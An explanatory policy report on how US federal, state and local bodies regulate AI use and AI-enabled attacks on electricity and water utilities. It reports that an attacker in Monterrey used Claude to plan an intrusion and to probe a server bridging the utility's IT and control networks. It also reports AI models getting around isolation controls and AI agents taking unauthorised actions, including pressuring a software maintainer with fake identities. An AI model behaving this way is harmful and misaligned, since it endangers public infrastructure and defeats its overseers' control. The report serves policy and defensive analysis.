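# Which Level of Government Should Set Rules for AI Use in Utilities and Water Systems

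## Who regulates utilities and water systems, and what counts as AI use?

Several levels of government oversee electricity, gas and water utilities in the United States. Congress writes national statutes, federal agencies regulate parts of each industry, state commissions set what many companies may charge, and cities own and run thousands of systems. This division of authority long predates utilities' use of artificial intelligence (AI), which now includes forecasting demand, inspecting power lines and answering customers. Attackers can also use AI to find ways into the computers that run pumps and breakers. No level of government clearly holds authority over the cybersecurity of the AI that utilities use, or over defence against attackers who use AI.

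### What "AI" covers here

People who call for "AI rules for utilities" may mean rules for the AI that a utility uses, the outside software that gains access to its systems, or the AI that attackers use. A rule written for one of these may not cover the others.

Salt River Project, a public power utility with 1.2 million electricity customers in Arizona, is a clear example of a utility using AI in its own work. It installed AI cameras to watch transmission lines that cross remote forest. The system alerts the utility's emergency team, which checks the footage before acting, and the vendor's staff review images to make the software better at telling a wildfire from a campfire. *AI and Utilities* (2026), a magazine issue published by the American Public Power Association, the trade group for community-owned utilities, describes the system.

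Many AI uses are limited to forecasting, fault detection or advice, and a fictional incident in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) suggests that regulating only software that controls equipment directly would miss many of the risks. The briefing comes from a working group of control-system suppliers at the International Society of Automation, an engineering association, with research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC (the industry-based body that drafts and enforces grid reliability standards). In the incident, an AI assistant has no control over equipment but advises an operator on how much power an electric-vehicle charging station may draw. The assistant relies on a load forecast that turns out to be wrong, and the station overloads the local line, cutting off service to the surrounding area.

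The suppliers would draw what they call a bright line between kinds of AI. Conventional machine learning, which engineers can test until they trust its behaviour, could act alone even in the most critical systems. Generative AI, whose output can differ from one run to the next on the same input, could only advise a person who then makes the decision. That is a sensible worry about chatbots in control rooms, but it does little for the suppliers' own story, where the bad number came from an ordinary machine-learning forecast and a human approved it. (Repeatable isn't the same as right.)

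When a utility uses outside software, the concern shifts to what the product can read and change, and who controls it. General Electric has a "digital twin" for its turbines, a computer model that combines live sensor readings with data from similar machines and from the plant owner's outage, inventory and finance systems. Operators can ask it questions in ordinary language. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is deploying several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise and plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes on their own. It declined to tell Utility Dive (2026), a trade news outlet, which processes the agents would handle.

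According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, most suppliers of industrial control systems already offer AI features, but sector regulators' rules typically bind owners and operators, not suppliers. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes an Idaho National Laboratory group's comparison of how vendors are building AI into the main grid control platforms. A utility may therefore acquire AI through a product it already owns, without anyone there deciding to adopt it.

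Attackers can use AI against a utility even if the utility has banned AI from its own offices. Writing malware for industrial equipment used to require deep knowledge of specialised protocols, the message formats that controllers accept. The American Public Power Association warns that a less skilled attacker can now have an AI tool analyse published protocol specifications and generate validly formatted control messages. A rule about how utilities buy AI would not stop such an attack.

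New York defines AI broadly. On September 17, 2026, the state's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The commission defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set, which covers both load forecasts and billing chatbots. It ordered utilities to file their policies and a complete inventory of their AI uses. The inventory can't list attackers' tools, though, and it will include a supplier's AI feature only if the utility knows about it.

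### Operational technology and office IT

How much harm AI can do in a utility depends heavily on which computers it can reach. Operational technology, or OT, is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In a water system, OT monitors tank levels, turns pumps on or off, adds chemicals and adjusts pressure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Office IT handles work such as billing and email. An OT failure can stop the water or spoil it, while a billing failure annoys customers.

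Utilities once kept the systems that control their equipment separate from their other computer networks. They have since connected them, partly so that an operator responsible for pipes across a county can open a valve remotely instead of driving to it. These connections also give outsiders a way to reach the equipment. In November 2023, an Iran-affiliated group hacked a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to halt pumping at one station and run the system by hand.

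*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot and colleagues, 2024) points out that utilities which deploy more AI also typically come to depend on wider network connections, because the software needs data from many places. That makes it harder to follow the old advice to keep electrical equipment off the open internet. Even a forecasting tool that never issues a command may therefore weaken the separation between OT and IT.

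### What each level can do

Federal agencies get their authority from Congress. In the Federal Power Act of 1935, Congress gave the federal government authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity and left each state in charge of its internal market. In 2005 it added mandatory reliability standards, including cybersecurity standards, for the bulk power system, which is the interconnected high-voltage grid and the generation it depends on. Congress can also override state law (preemption) or preserve part of it through a savings clause.

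Sector regulators are the federal agencies with legal power over one industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity. It approves the reliability standards that NERC drafts, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards on security. NERC audits companies and fines violators. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets security requirements for pipelines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets health standards for drinking water and can penalise systems that break them.

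FERC may also be able to regulate some uses of AI through its authority over prices. The Supreme Court has held that FERC may regulate practices that directly affect wholesale electricity rates, and Slate and colleagues think a utility's use of AI, perhaps even a local use, could qualify. That is a prediction about how a future case might go. Even if it is right, AI's effect on prices would be an odd basis for a security rule.

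A sector risk management agency coordinates security work across an industry, assesses risks and passes on warnings, but that role gives it no power to issue binding rules. The Energy Department holds the role for energy and EPA holds it for water. EPA therefore regulates contaminants but mostly coordinates on cybersecurity. Hinchman told the subcommittee that efforts to improve the water sector's cybersecurity are voluntary, and that EPA had found significant limits in its legal authority to close the gaps.

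*Critical Risks*, from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, traces this weakness to the history of the federal list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. It argues that the list developed after the September 11 attacks to help agencies share information, and that Congress later began to attach regulation to a structure that wasn't designed for it. Mercatus is generally wary of AI regulation, so it is likely to stress this point, but EPA's experience fits its account.

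State legislatures can pass laws governing utilities in their states, subject to federal law. They create state utility commissions and decide which utilities those commissions oversee. They can also impose requirements directly on systems that no commission oversees, such as a city water department.

State utility commissions set rates and service rules. The New York Public Service Commission describes its mandate as safe and reliable service "at just and reasonable rates", and most commissions have a similar mandate. They can investigate companies, penalise those that disobey, and order reports, as New York has done on AI. Their everyday power is over costs. A company that buys AI software will usually want its customers to pay for it, and the commission decides whether they must. It also decides whether the purchase is an operating expense or a capital investment. Under traditional rate-making,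 a company earns a return on capital investments, so this decision can influence whether a utility buys software or builds its own data center.

State drinking-water agencies enforce federal health standards and any the state has added. EPA lets states that meet federal conditions run this program, and nearly all do. Agency staff inspect treatment plants, order repairs and impose fines. They know water chemistry and plant operation and have no role in setting rates.

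Local owners make most of the decisions, though most accounts mention them last. A city council, utility board or company management chooses the software, writes the policy on who may use it, hires the one person who understands the control system, and finds the money. In water systems, Hinchman notes, the legal requirements for clean and safe water can take funding priority over cybersecurity.

### Ownership, and why it decides so much

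Investor-owned utilities belong to shareholders and usually hold a local monopoly. State commissions exist largely to stop them from abusing it. Municipal utilities belong to a city or another public body, and most states leave their rates to the council or board on the theory that customers can vote the managers out. Cooperatives belong to their customers, who elect a board. Some states also put cooperatives or municipal systems under the commission, but commission orders often apply only to investor-owned utilities.

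The American Public Power Association represents publicly owned utilities that serve more than 55 million people in about 2,000 towns and cities. Many of these cities also run water and sewer systems, and some run gas. One small staff may therefore deal with several federal agencies, while no state commission reviews its technology budget.

Ownership matters much less on the high-voltage grid. Congress wrote the 2005 reliability law to cover municipal and cooperative owners of bulk power equipment as well as private companies, so coverage depends on the equipment and its importance to the grid. The table summarizes the general pattern, but individual states depart from it.

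| System | Who sets security rules | Who inspects | Who approves spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | NERC drafts and FERC approves the CIP standards | NERC and its regional bodies; FERC can also audit | FERC through transmission rates; state commissions where the cost sits in retail rates |
| Local electricity distribution | Largely left to the state legislature or commission, if either acts | State commission, mainly for investor-owned companies | State commission for investor-owned; council or board for municipal; usually the elected board for cooperatives |
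| Interstate pipelines | TSA, for operators it treats as critical | TSA for security; Transportation Department for safety | FERC, through the rates pipelines charge |
| Local gas | TSA, for operators it treats as critical; otherwise the state, if it acts | TSA for those operators' security; usually the state commission for safety | State commission for investor-owned; council or board for municipal |
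| Private water | No binding federal cybersecurity standard, though larger systems must assess their own risks; some states add rules | State drinking-water agency, mainly for health | Usually the state commission |
| Municipal water | Same as private water | State drinking-water agency, mainly for health | City council or water board |

FERC and the state commissions decide what spending a company may recover from customers, often after it has spent the money. They rarely approve a purchase in advance, but the fear of a refusal shapes what companies buy. A city council votes on the budget itself.

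### How far utilities have adopted AI

The most specific adoption figures come from L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, which reports that 62 percent of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand, 53 percent for predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring, and 48 percent for customer service. These survey results are a poor guide to American utilities as a whole, thousands of which are small local systems. They also don't measure how much each utility uses AI, since one with a single modest forecasting tool may count the same as one that relies on AI all day.

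For comparison, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use among all American businesses at 17 to 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. Utilities look well ahead, but the two surveys covered different populations, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

There is less data on AI use in water systems. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the sector's main professional body, ran a voluntary survey of 2,171 water professionals across North America. It found that 56 percent of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI and 49 percent had no policy governing its use, according to AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026). Neither figure measures actual use. About two-thirds of respondents were experienced staff at systems with more than 10,000 connections, according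 to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report* (2026), so the results are weak evidence about the small systems that make up most of the sector. A survey of 100 professionals, summarised in WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), found AI adoption "almost nonexistent".

Cooperatives fall somewhere in between. *Using AI to Benefit Co-op Operations* (2026), an advisory from the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, reports that North Carolina Electric Membership Corporation uses machine learning to predict demand peaks and that Vermont Electric Cooperative uses an AI tool to analyse outages and predict weak points in its grid. It also reports that 54 percent of respondents at the association's 2024 conferences expressed an interest in AI, but this figure does not measure adoption.

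Regulators are not much better informed. When New York's commission ordered its inventory, it wrote that the extent of AI in the state's utility operations "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported.

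## What has AI changed about the danger?

So far, AI has mostly made old weaknesses in utilities faster and easier to exploit. Attackers could already reach water systems' controls without AI. The Iran-linked group that hacked the Pennsylvania water system in November 2023 also got into a handful of other utilities and infrastructure organisations. In the same week, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) hit a water utility in North Texas. These attacks had no apparent effect on water supplies, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks against U.S. water supply inspire policymakers, system operators* (2023). Since then, attackers have started using AI tools, and utilities have installed AI that can fail without an attack.

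### The Monterrey intrusion

The most detailed evidence of AI use in an attack on a water utility comes from Monterrey, in northern Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material in late February and brought in Dragos, an industrial control system security company, to study the part that concerned Monterrey's water and drainage utility.

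According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, which draws on more than 350 recovered files, the attacker relied on two commercial products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran most of the tools. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote structured summaries in Spanish.

The attacker got into the utility's office IT network in January and had Claude survey it, without stating any interest in control systems. Claude still picked out a server that carries data between the office network and the operational technology (OT), rated it a valuable target, and tried a large batch of likely passwords on its login page, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the OT.

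Dragos is careful about how little this proves. The techniques were already public, and Claude supplied no new way of attacking industrial equipment. Nor had Dragos, when it published in May 2026, seen any real attacker use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. What changed was the pace. Claude singled out the server within hours of reaching the office network, and the attacker built and revised tools in hours where Dragos would expect days or weeks. (Nobody ran the same intrusion without AI, so the time saved is an expert's estimate.)

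More worryingly, the attacker showed no real knowledge of OT. A thief after government records might well have ignored that server. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing threat information, concluded in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that AI enlarges the pool of people who can target control systems and shortens the time a utility has to notice them.

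Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, also argues that prevention alone is becoming inadequate and that utilities need such monitoring. The advice may still be right, but in Monterrey, as far as anyone can tell, a login page with a single password withstood the attack.

### The 2026 attacks on American water systems

Six months later, attackers got much further in the United States with cruder methods. EPA (2026) had warned in April that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting controls at drinking water and wastewater systems. On July 26 and 27, a coordinated attack struck dozens of systems in Minnesota, and reports from other states followed within days.

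*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and EPA, describes a simple method. Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that switch pumps and valves. The attackers connected to controllers that utilities had left reachable from the internet, then changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer see the equipment or, in some cases, control it. The agencies wrote that the attackers were "turning on" passwords, which suggests some of the controllers had none.

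Published counts of the victims look contradictory, but most of the differences come from dates and from what each source was counting:

- On July 28, Minnesota officials reported more than 30 targeted systems in their state alone, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026).
- On July 30, the FBI said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to it since July 27.
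- On August 4, a news count reached 12 states. Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) credits it to ABC News.
- On August 10, Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, gave at least 30 systems in 12 states. That figure for systems is too low, since Minnesota's 30-odd and the nine that Michigan confirmed already exceed it.
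- On August 27, the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) still gave at least seven states, but only for July.
- Also in late August, Route Fifty's *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (2026) put the number at nine states in its subheading and at least seven in its text. It gave no source for the nine.

The attacks appear to have hit at least 12 states by early August, and the FBI had confirmed seven of them by July 30. About 40 of the affected systems are in Minnesota and Michigan.

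Braham, a Minnesota city with under 2,000 residents, had one of the worst disruptions that any town has described publicly. Public works staff noticed that the well feeding the water tower was malfunctioning. Hackers had shut down the control system for the well and the treatment plant, Willson reported. Staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The city asked residents to conserve water for several hours, but nobody lost service because the tower usually holds two days' supply.

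Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations. It took the controllers off the cellular network and ran the sites by hand until it had dealt with the breach. Other utilities reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Michael Garcia, a former policy official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Willson that some utilities issued precautionary boil-water notices.

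The FBI and EPA did not mention any use of AI in these attacks in their July alert, and neither did the Congressional Research Service a month later. The attackers may still have used AI, since a script it wrote can look much like any other to the victim. But they would hardly need it to change the settings on a device that has no password.

Federal agencies did report AI use in a separate case three weeks later. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August 19 advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who used AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Energy and water were among the most targeted sectors. The agencies reported no outages and thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They did not link this campaign to the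 July attacks, which involved Rockwell devices. Those attacks did cause disruption, but the government had reported no AI use in them by the end of August.

Most outside experts blamed weaknesses that utilities had known about for years. Garcia called the missing protections "basic cybersecurity controls we've known about for, honestly, decades". Discussing the Siemens scripts with Route Fifty, Dan Moore of FusionAuth, a software company, acknowledged that AI made attackers faster but said they didn't need it to find new flaws because utilities had left so many old ones unpatched. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, however, thought the hackers were becoming more sophisticated.

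The July evidence favors Garcia and Moore's argument, but it doesn't settle how much AI matters. A badly protected controller in a small town was always easy to attack, but it was partly protected because few people knew how to find it or what to do once they were in. In the August advisory, the five agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts. If that is right, utilities can no longer count on obscurity, and a weakness that did no harm for twenty years may cause harm in the next two.

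### How capable the attackers' tools have become

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in spring 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could finish on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened. It also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

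The test conditions favoured the models. AISI notes that its ranges begin at initial access to the network and that nobody was defending them. The ranges also had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts.

These are big differences from real life for a large bank with a security team. They matter less for a small water utility, which, as Willson notes, rarely has the expertise to keep up even basic precautions. In Braham, the first sign of the attack that staff noticed was a malfunctioning well.

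The Monterrey attacker relied on commercial services, but attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this lag might not hold for the larger jumps that closed models had made that spring. If it does hold, open-weight models will be able to carry out the same attacks as closed models about half a year after them.

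Criminals already use automated tools of this kind. The FBI described one, ARTEX, in a November alert that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted. ARTEX is a free program for testing network security, built around a large language model, and attackers have used it since at least August to automate most stages of a break-in. Some attackers went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI listed energy among the targeted industries, but not water.

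On December 5 the FBI widened the warning, saying that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local agencies and infrastructure organisations. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI named no victims and gave no count, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The warning is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure organisations are under way, but weak evidence about utilities, because the FBI did not report that any power or water company had lost control of its equipment.

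### Failures with no attacker

*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to answer automated attacks with automatic containment, which cuts off a suspicious account or machine without waiting for a person. In an office, a false alarm may lose somebody a morning's work, but in a water plant it could cut an operator off from a pump, which is roughly what the July attackers did. The FBI and EPA's advice to practise running equipment by hand would help after either a false alarm or an attack.

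An AI system with permission to act can also do things that nobody approved. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the grid security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, collects recent examples from outside the utility industry. During OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and ran code on systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Of 122 cyber test runs that AISI examined, 10 included steps by AI agents that the testers had not authorised. The worst involved an agent that submitted malicious code to a public software project and used made-up identities to put pressure on one of its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code.

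Those agents were taking part in hacking tests, so the 10-in-122 rate doesn't apply to a scheduling assistant at an electric company. The cases matter because skilled operators trusted a boundary that failed. A utility that lets an agent work through an engineer's account may give it all of the engineer's access, including the ability to change settings on live equipment. Ampyx advises utilities to check where an agent could inherit a user's privileges or gain new ones.

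A forecasting model can become less accurate even when its software hasn't changed since engineers tested it, a problem called drift. The model learns from past years how demand varies with the weather, the hour and the season, so its errors grow when that pattern shifts, for example because households buy electric cars or a factory closes. Drift could produce the kind of bad forecast that overloaded the line in the control-system suppliers' fictional charging-station incident. A utility can catch it by comparing forecasts with metered demand, provided it assigns someone to do so.

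A supplier can also change an AI tool from outside the utility. It may switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years ago, or update the model so that an operator sees a different recommendation for the same readings. Utilities have mature procedures for testing and approving changes to their systems, but Ampyx warns that changes like these may never go through them. The procedures depend on somebody filing a request, and in these cases nobody at the utility has changed anything.

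The evidence for failures from inside is weaker than the evidence for attacks, because Ampyx sells advice on such problems and none of the incidents it cites happened at a utility. But the mechanism is ordinary, and a phone that behaves differently after an overnight update is a harmless example of it.

### Which dangers cross state lines

Supplier updates are the strongest argument for a national rule. One company may sell the same AI feature to utilities in forty states, and a faulty update could reach all of them on the same day. A small town has little power to make such a large supplier give advance notice of updates, and fifty different state notice rules would be a clumsy substitute for a national one.

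Contractors raise a similar problem. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside firms had given several of the July victims similar network set-ups, so an attacker who succeeded against one customer could use the same method on others. Attackers who use AI can also exploit shared suppliers. In one ARTEX campaign, a breach affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations.

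Utility regulators can do little about the attackers' tools. The developer of ARTEX took down the original in October, but copies kept spreading. Governments can trace attack campaigns and warn likely victims. That work is mostly federal because the attackers are often abroad, and a city of 2,000 people can't deter a foreign military. President Trump blamed the states for the July attacks and doubted that Iran was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that U.S. intelligence agencies were confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind the attacks but had not formally attributed them.

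Drift and unapproved actions look like more local problems. Whether software may open a valve on its own, who must approve the command and how large a forecasting error is tolerable all depend on the plant. A state commission, city council or cooperative board could require its utility to answer those questions in writing without dictating the answers. The high-voltage grid is an exception because one operator's mistake can spread to its neighbours.

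Exposed controllers and missing passwords are the most local weaknesses, since the utility or its contractor can fix them. EPA says such improvements often depend more on changing procedures than on buying expensive equipment. The damage is usually local too. The Congressional Research Service says that water systems generally don't connect to one another, so an attack on one would not cut off water to several states. By contrast, a transmission grid failure could cut off power to several states, and the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown disrupted fuel supplies across the Southeast. The Service adds that some water systems serve millions of people, so even a local failure could be serious.

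Harm that crosses state lines wouldn't by itself justify a federal rule on water-system passwords, but widespread failure to fix known gaps may. Cities have had the advice for decades, and attackers still found the same gaps in at least 12 states within about ten days. Two Democratic senators responded with a bill that would let EPA require utilities to fix the weaknesses it finds. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee that handles water policy, said the utilities needed more resources. The rule would hardly vary from place to place, since a controller shouldn't be on the open internet in Braham or in Houston. Checking compliance is harder to do nationally, because somebody has to visit each plant, or at least scan its network, and know what to look for.

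## Do the mandatory security rules for the power grid cover AI?

The rules cover some AI tools on the high-voltage grid and almost none on local distribution lines. Unlike most water plants, the high-voltage grid already has federal oversight, with auditors who check security against written national standards and can fine owners who fall short. But NERC wrote those standards with servers, passwords and locked doors in mind, so they apply to an AI tool mainly where it involves one of those things.

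### The 2003 blackout and section 215

The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast, and for decades utilities followed its reliability standards voluntarily. On August 14, 2003, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off one after another. The failures spread until about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power. An alarm program in the local utility's control room had stopped working that afternoon, though nobody had attacked it, and the operators didn't know for more than an hour.

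A joint American and Canadian task force found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards, and in 2004 it urged Congress to make them mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, FERC certifies one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, and it chose NERC in 2006. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. FERC approved the first CIP standards, which cover security, in January 2008.

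Section 215 applies to all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system outside Alaska and Hawaii. It also preserves some state authority to act on reliability.

### How NERC and FERC make a standard

A standard begins as a written request, and a NERC committee of industry representatives decides whether to take it up. A drafting team then writes the text. Its members are mostly engineers and security staff from companies that will have to comply. The team publishes drafts, answers comments and holds a ballot. Voters fall into ten groups, including transmission owners, generators and electricity customers, and a draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. NERC's board then adopts the standard and files it with FERC.

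FERC can approve the standard or send it back, but it can't edit the text, and by statute it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. But under section 215(d)(5), FERC may order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter", and its own rules let it set a deadline. A recent example is FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, a July 2026 order about data centers and other large computing loads.

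FERC could order a standard on AI in control rooms, but utility employees would write it and the industry would vote on it. Their involvement helps because a rule that ignores how a control room works can cause an outage, but it also lets the industry stall. In 2024, industry voters repeatedly rejected a draft standard on how solar, wind and battery plants should behave during grid disturbances as a FERC deadline approached. NERC's board had to invoke a special rule for the first time to finish the standard.

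Once a standard is in force, six regional organisations do most of the auditing on NERC's behalf. FERC runs some security audits itself. Its staff request data, interview employees, visit sites and watch operations, according to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, a blog post by Industrial Defender, which sells compliance software. NERC and its regional organisations propose penalties, which FERC can review. The legal maximum exceeds $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual fines are usually far smaller. One of the largest for security violations was $10 million in 2019, for 127 violations by a company that news outlets identified as Duke Energy.

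### How long one standard takes

After the Monterrey intrusion, Dragos advised utilities to monitor activity inside their control networks as well as at the edges. FERC had wanted the same thing on the high-voltage grid for years. The resulting standard, CIP-015, has this timetable:

- In January 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on internal network monitoring.
- In June 2025, FERC approved the first version and ordered NERC to extend it to access control systems outside the protected part of the network, as a presentation from MRO (2026), the regional organisation for the upper Midwest, records.
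- In June 2026, NERC filed the revised version, CIP-015-2. FERC approved it on August 10 in a two-page order that nobody had opposed.
- On October 1, 2028, the first version takes effect at the more important control centers.
- On October 1, 2029, the revised version replaces it and extends monitoring to the access control systems at those centers.
- On October 1, 2031, the last requirements take effect, for access systems at other covered sites.

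That is almost nine years from the first order to full compliance, and most of the delay comes after the drafting. NERC and FERC took 14 months to order, write and approve the revision, but its implementation plan ties the compliance dates to those of the first version. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* finds that FERC could have approved it as late as October 2028 without changing any of the revision's compliance dates.

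Utilities need some of this time to buy monitoring equipment, install it in control networks that can't go down, and train people to read the output. But if FERC ordered an AI standard today and it took as long as the revised version, the last requirements would take effect in 2033. Attackers' AI tools are improving much faster than that. NERC could reasonably give utilities months to comply with a rule that doesn't require new hardware, such as one requiring them to record which model version their operators are using.

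### Which parts of the grid the rules cover

The statute defines the bulk power system in general terms, so NERC and FERC use a numerical test to decide which equipment the standards cover. Transmission lines and equipment operating at 100 kilovolts (kV) or above are generally covered, with exceptions such as some lines that only feed local customers. Generators are covered if they connect at 100 kV or above and exceed 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of capacity close to megawatts) for a single unit or 75 MVA for a whole plant. Most solar, wind and battery plants fall under a separate provision, which also sets a 75 MVA threshold for the whole plant.

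NERC has also begun to register smaller solar, wind and battery plants, down to 20 MVA and 60 kV. Their owners must then meet some reliability standards, but the CIP standards protect only systems tied to the larger equipment. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* warns that readers of FERC's documents could easily confuse the two thresholds.

Passing the size test doesn't settle how strict the rules are. Utilities must rate their covered computer systems as high, medium or low impact, according to how much harm their loss or misuse could do:

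| Rating | Typical systems | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centers that oversee a region or run large parts of the transmission network | Meet the full set of CIP requirements, including tests of many changes before they go live |
| Medium | Smaller control centers; plants of 1,500 megawatts or more at one site; 500 kV substations and other major ones | Meet most of the same requirements, with some exemptions for sites that have no outside network connection |
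| Low | Everything else above the size thresholds | Follow a shorter security plan that covers matters such as physical access, network access and incident response |

Sites are mostly rated individually. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised FERC for approving the thresholds based on an analysis that did not consider a coordinated attack on many smaller sites in different places. That criticism seems stronger after the July 2026 attacks on small water systems. A hundred lightly protected sites may together be a more attractive target than one well-defended control center, especially if AI makes it easy to attack them all at once.

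FERC has since moved toward GAO's position. In March 2026 it approved CIP-003-11, a stronger standard for low-impact systems (Federal Register, 2026). The standard requires owners to authenticate remote users and to look for malicious traffic at sites with outside connections. Neither requirement mentions AI, but both would make an automated break-in harder.

### The fight over local distribution

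Section 215 excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy." These are mostly the lower-voltage lines and substations that carry power from the transmission network to homes and businesses, along with the computers that control them. NERC can't extend its rules to them by changing its definitions, and FERC can't order it to.

FERC staff have long complained about this exclusion. Around 2010, Joseph McClelland, then head of FERC's reliability office, told congressional committees that it left out nearly all the grid equipment in some large cities, including New York. An attack there could cut power to millions of people without touching any equipment FERC's security rules covered.

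Smart meters and automated switches made the argument more pressing. In 2007 Congress asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory, to coordinate technical standards for the "smart grid", and told FERC to adopt them once there was enough consensus. In 2011 FERC declined to adopt the first set, which included security standards, citing too little consensus. Adopting them would not have helped much anyway, because the law didn't clearly give FERC power to enforce such standards, and GAO found in January 2011 that FERC had no coordinated way to check whether utilities followed them voluntarily.

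Efforts to give FERC more authority had only narrow success. In 2010 the House passed a bill that would have let FERC issue emergency security orders, some of which could have covered local equipment serving important military sites, but the Senate didn't pass it. In 2015 Congress gave a similar power to the Energy Secretary, who can issue orders to protect the grid, including local lines that serve designated defence facilities, during an emergency that the President declares. That could help in a crisis, but it isn't a standing security requirement.

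GAO returned to the subject in March 2021 and found that distribution systems were becoming more vulnerable, partly because of remote access and links to business networks. Federal standards generally did not apply to the distribution utilities it reviewed. Some states had begun to ask about cybersecurity in their routine oversight, and some utilities had hired specialists. GAO found that the Energy Department's plans for grid security did not fully address risks to distribution systems, such as those from suppliers, because the department had put generation and transmission first.

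GAO did not recommend extending the CIP standards to distribution. It asked the Energy Department to plan better with states and industry, and noted that nobody understood well how much damage an attack on distribution could do. The main weakness in the case for a federal rule is that a cyberattack on one city's distribution system would probably leave the rest of the grid running, while a CIP-style programme for thousands of small utilities would cost their customers a lot. The best counterargument is that the risk is no longer confined to one city. A company that remotely manages home batteries, car chargers or rooftop solar in many cities can switch a large amount of power at once, and so could an attacker who took over its software.

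Congress hasn't removed the exclusion, and change since 2021 has come mostly through voluntary guidance and reinterpretation. State regulators and the Energy Department published voluntary security baselines for distribution in 2024. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025), FERC staff told utilities in a 2025 audit report to consider small generators and batteries when they rate their control centers. A center may therefore get a higher rating because of equipment on distribution lines, even though the CIP standards don't cover that equipment.

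### What FERC's auditors found about AI

On October 13, 2026, FERC staff released a report on their security audits. One of its lessons concerned AI tools that give people access to protected grid computers or to sensitive information about them. According to Ampyx Cyber, auditors found that utilities were increasingly building these tools into networks subject to the CIP standards. Utilities generally had them under control but varied in how they handled the tools' access.

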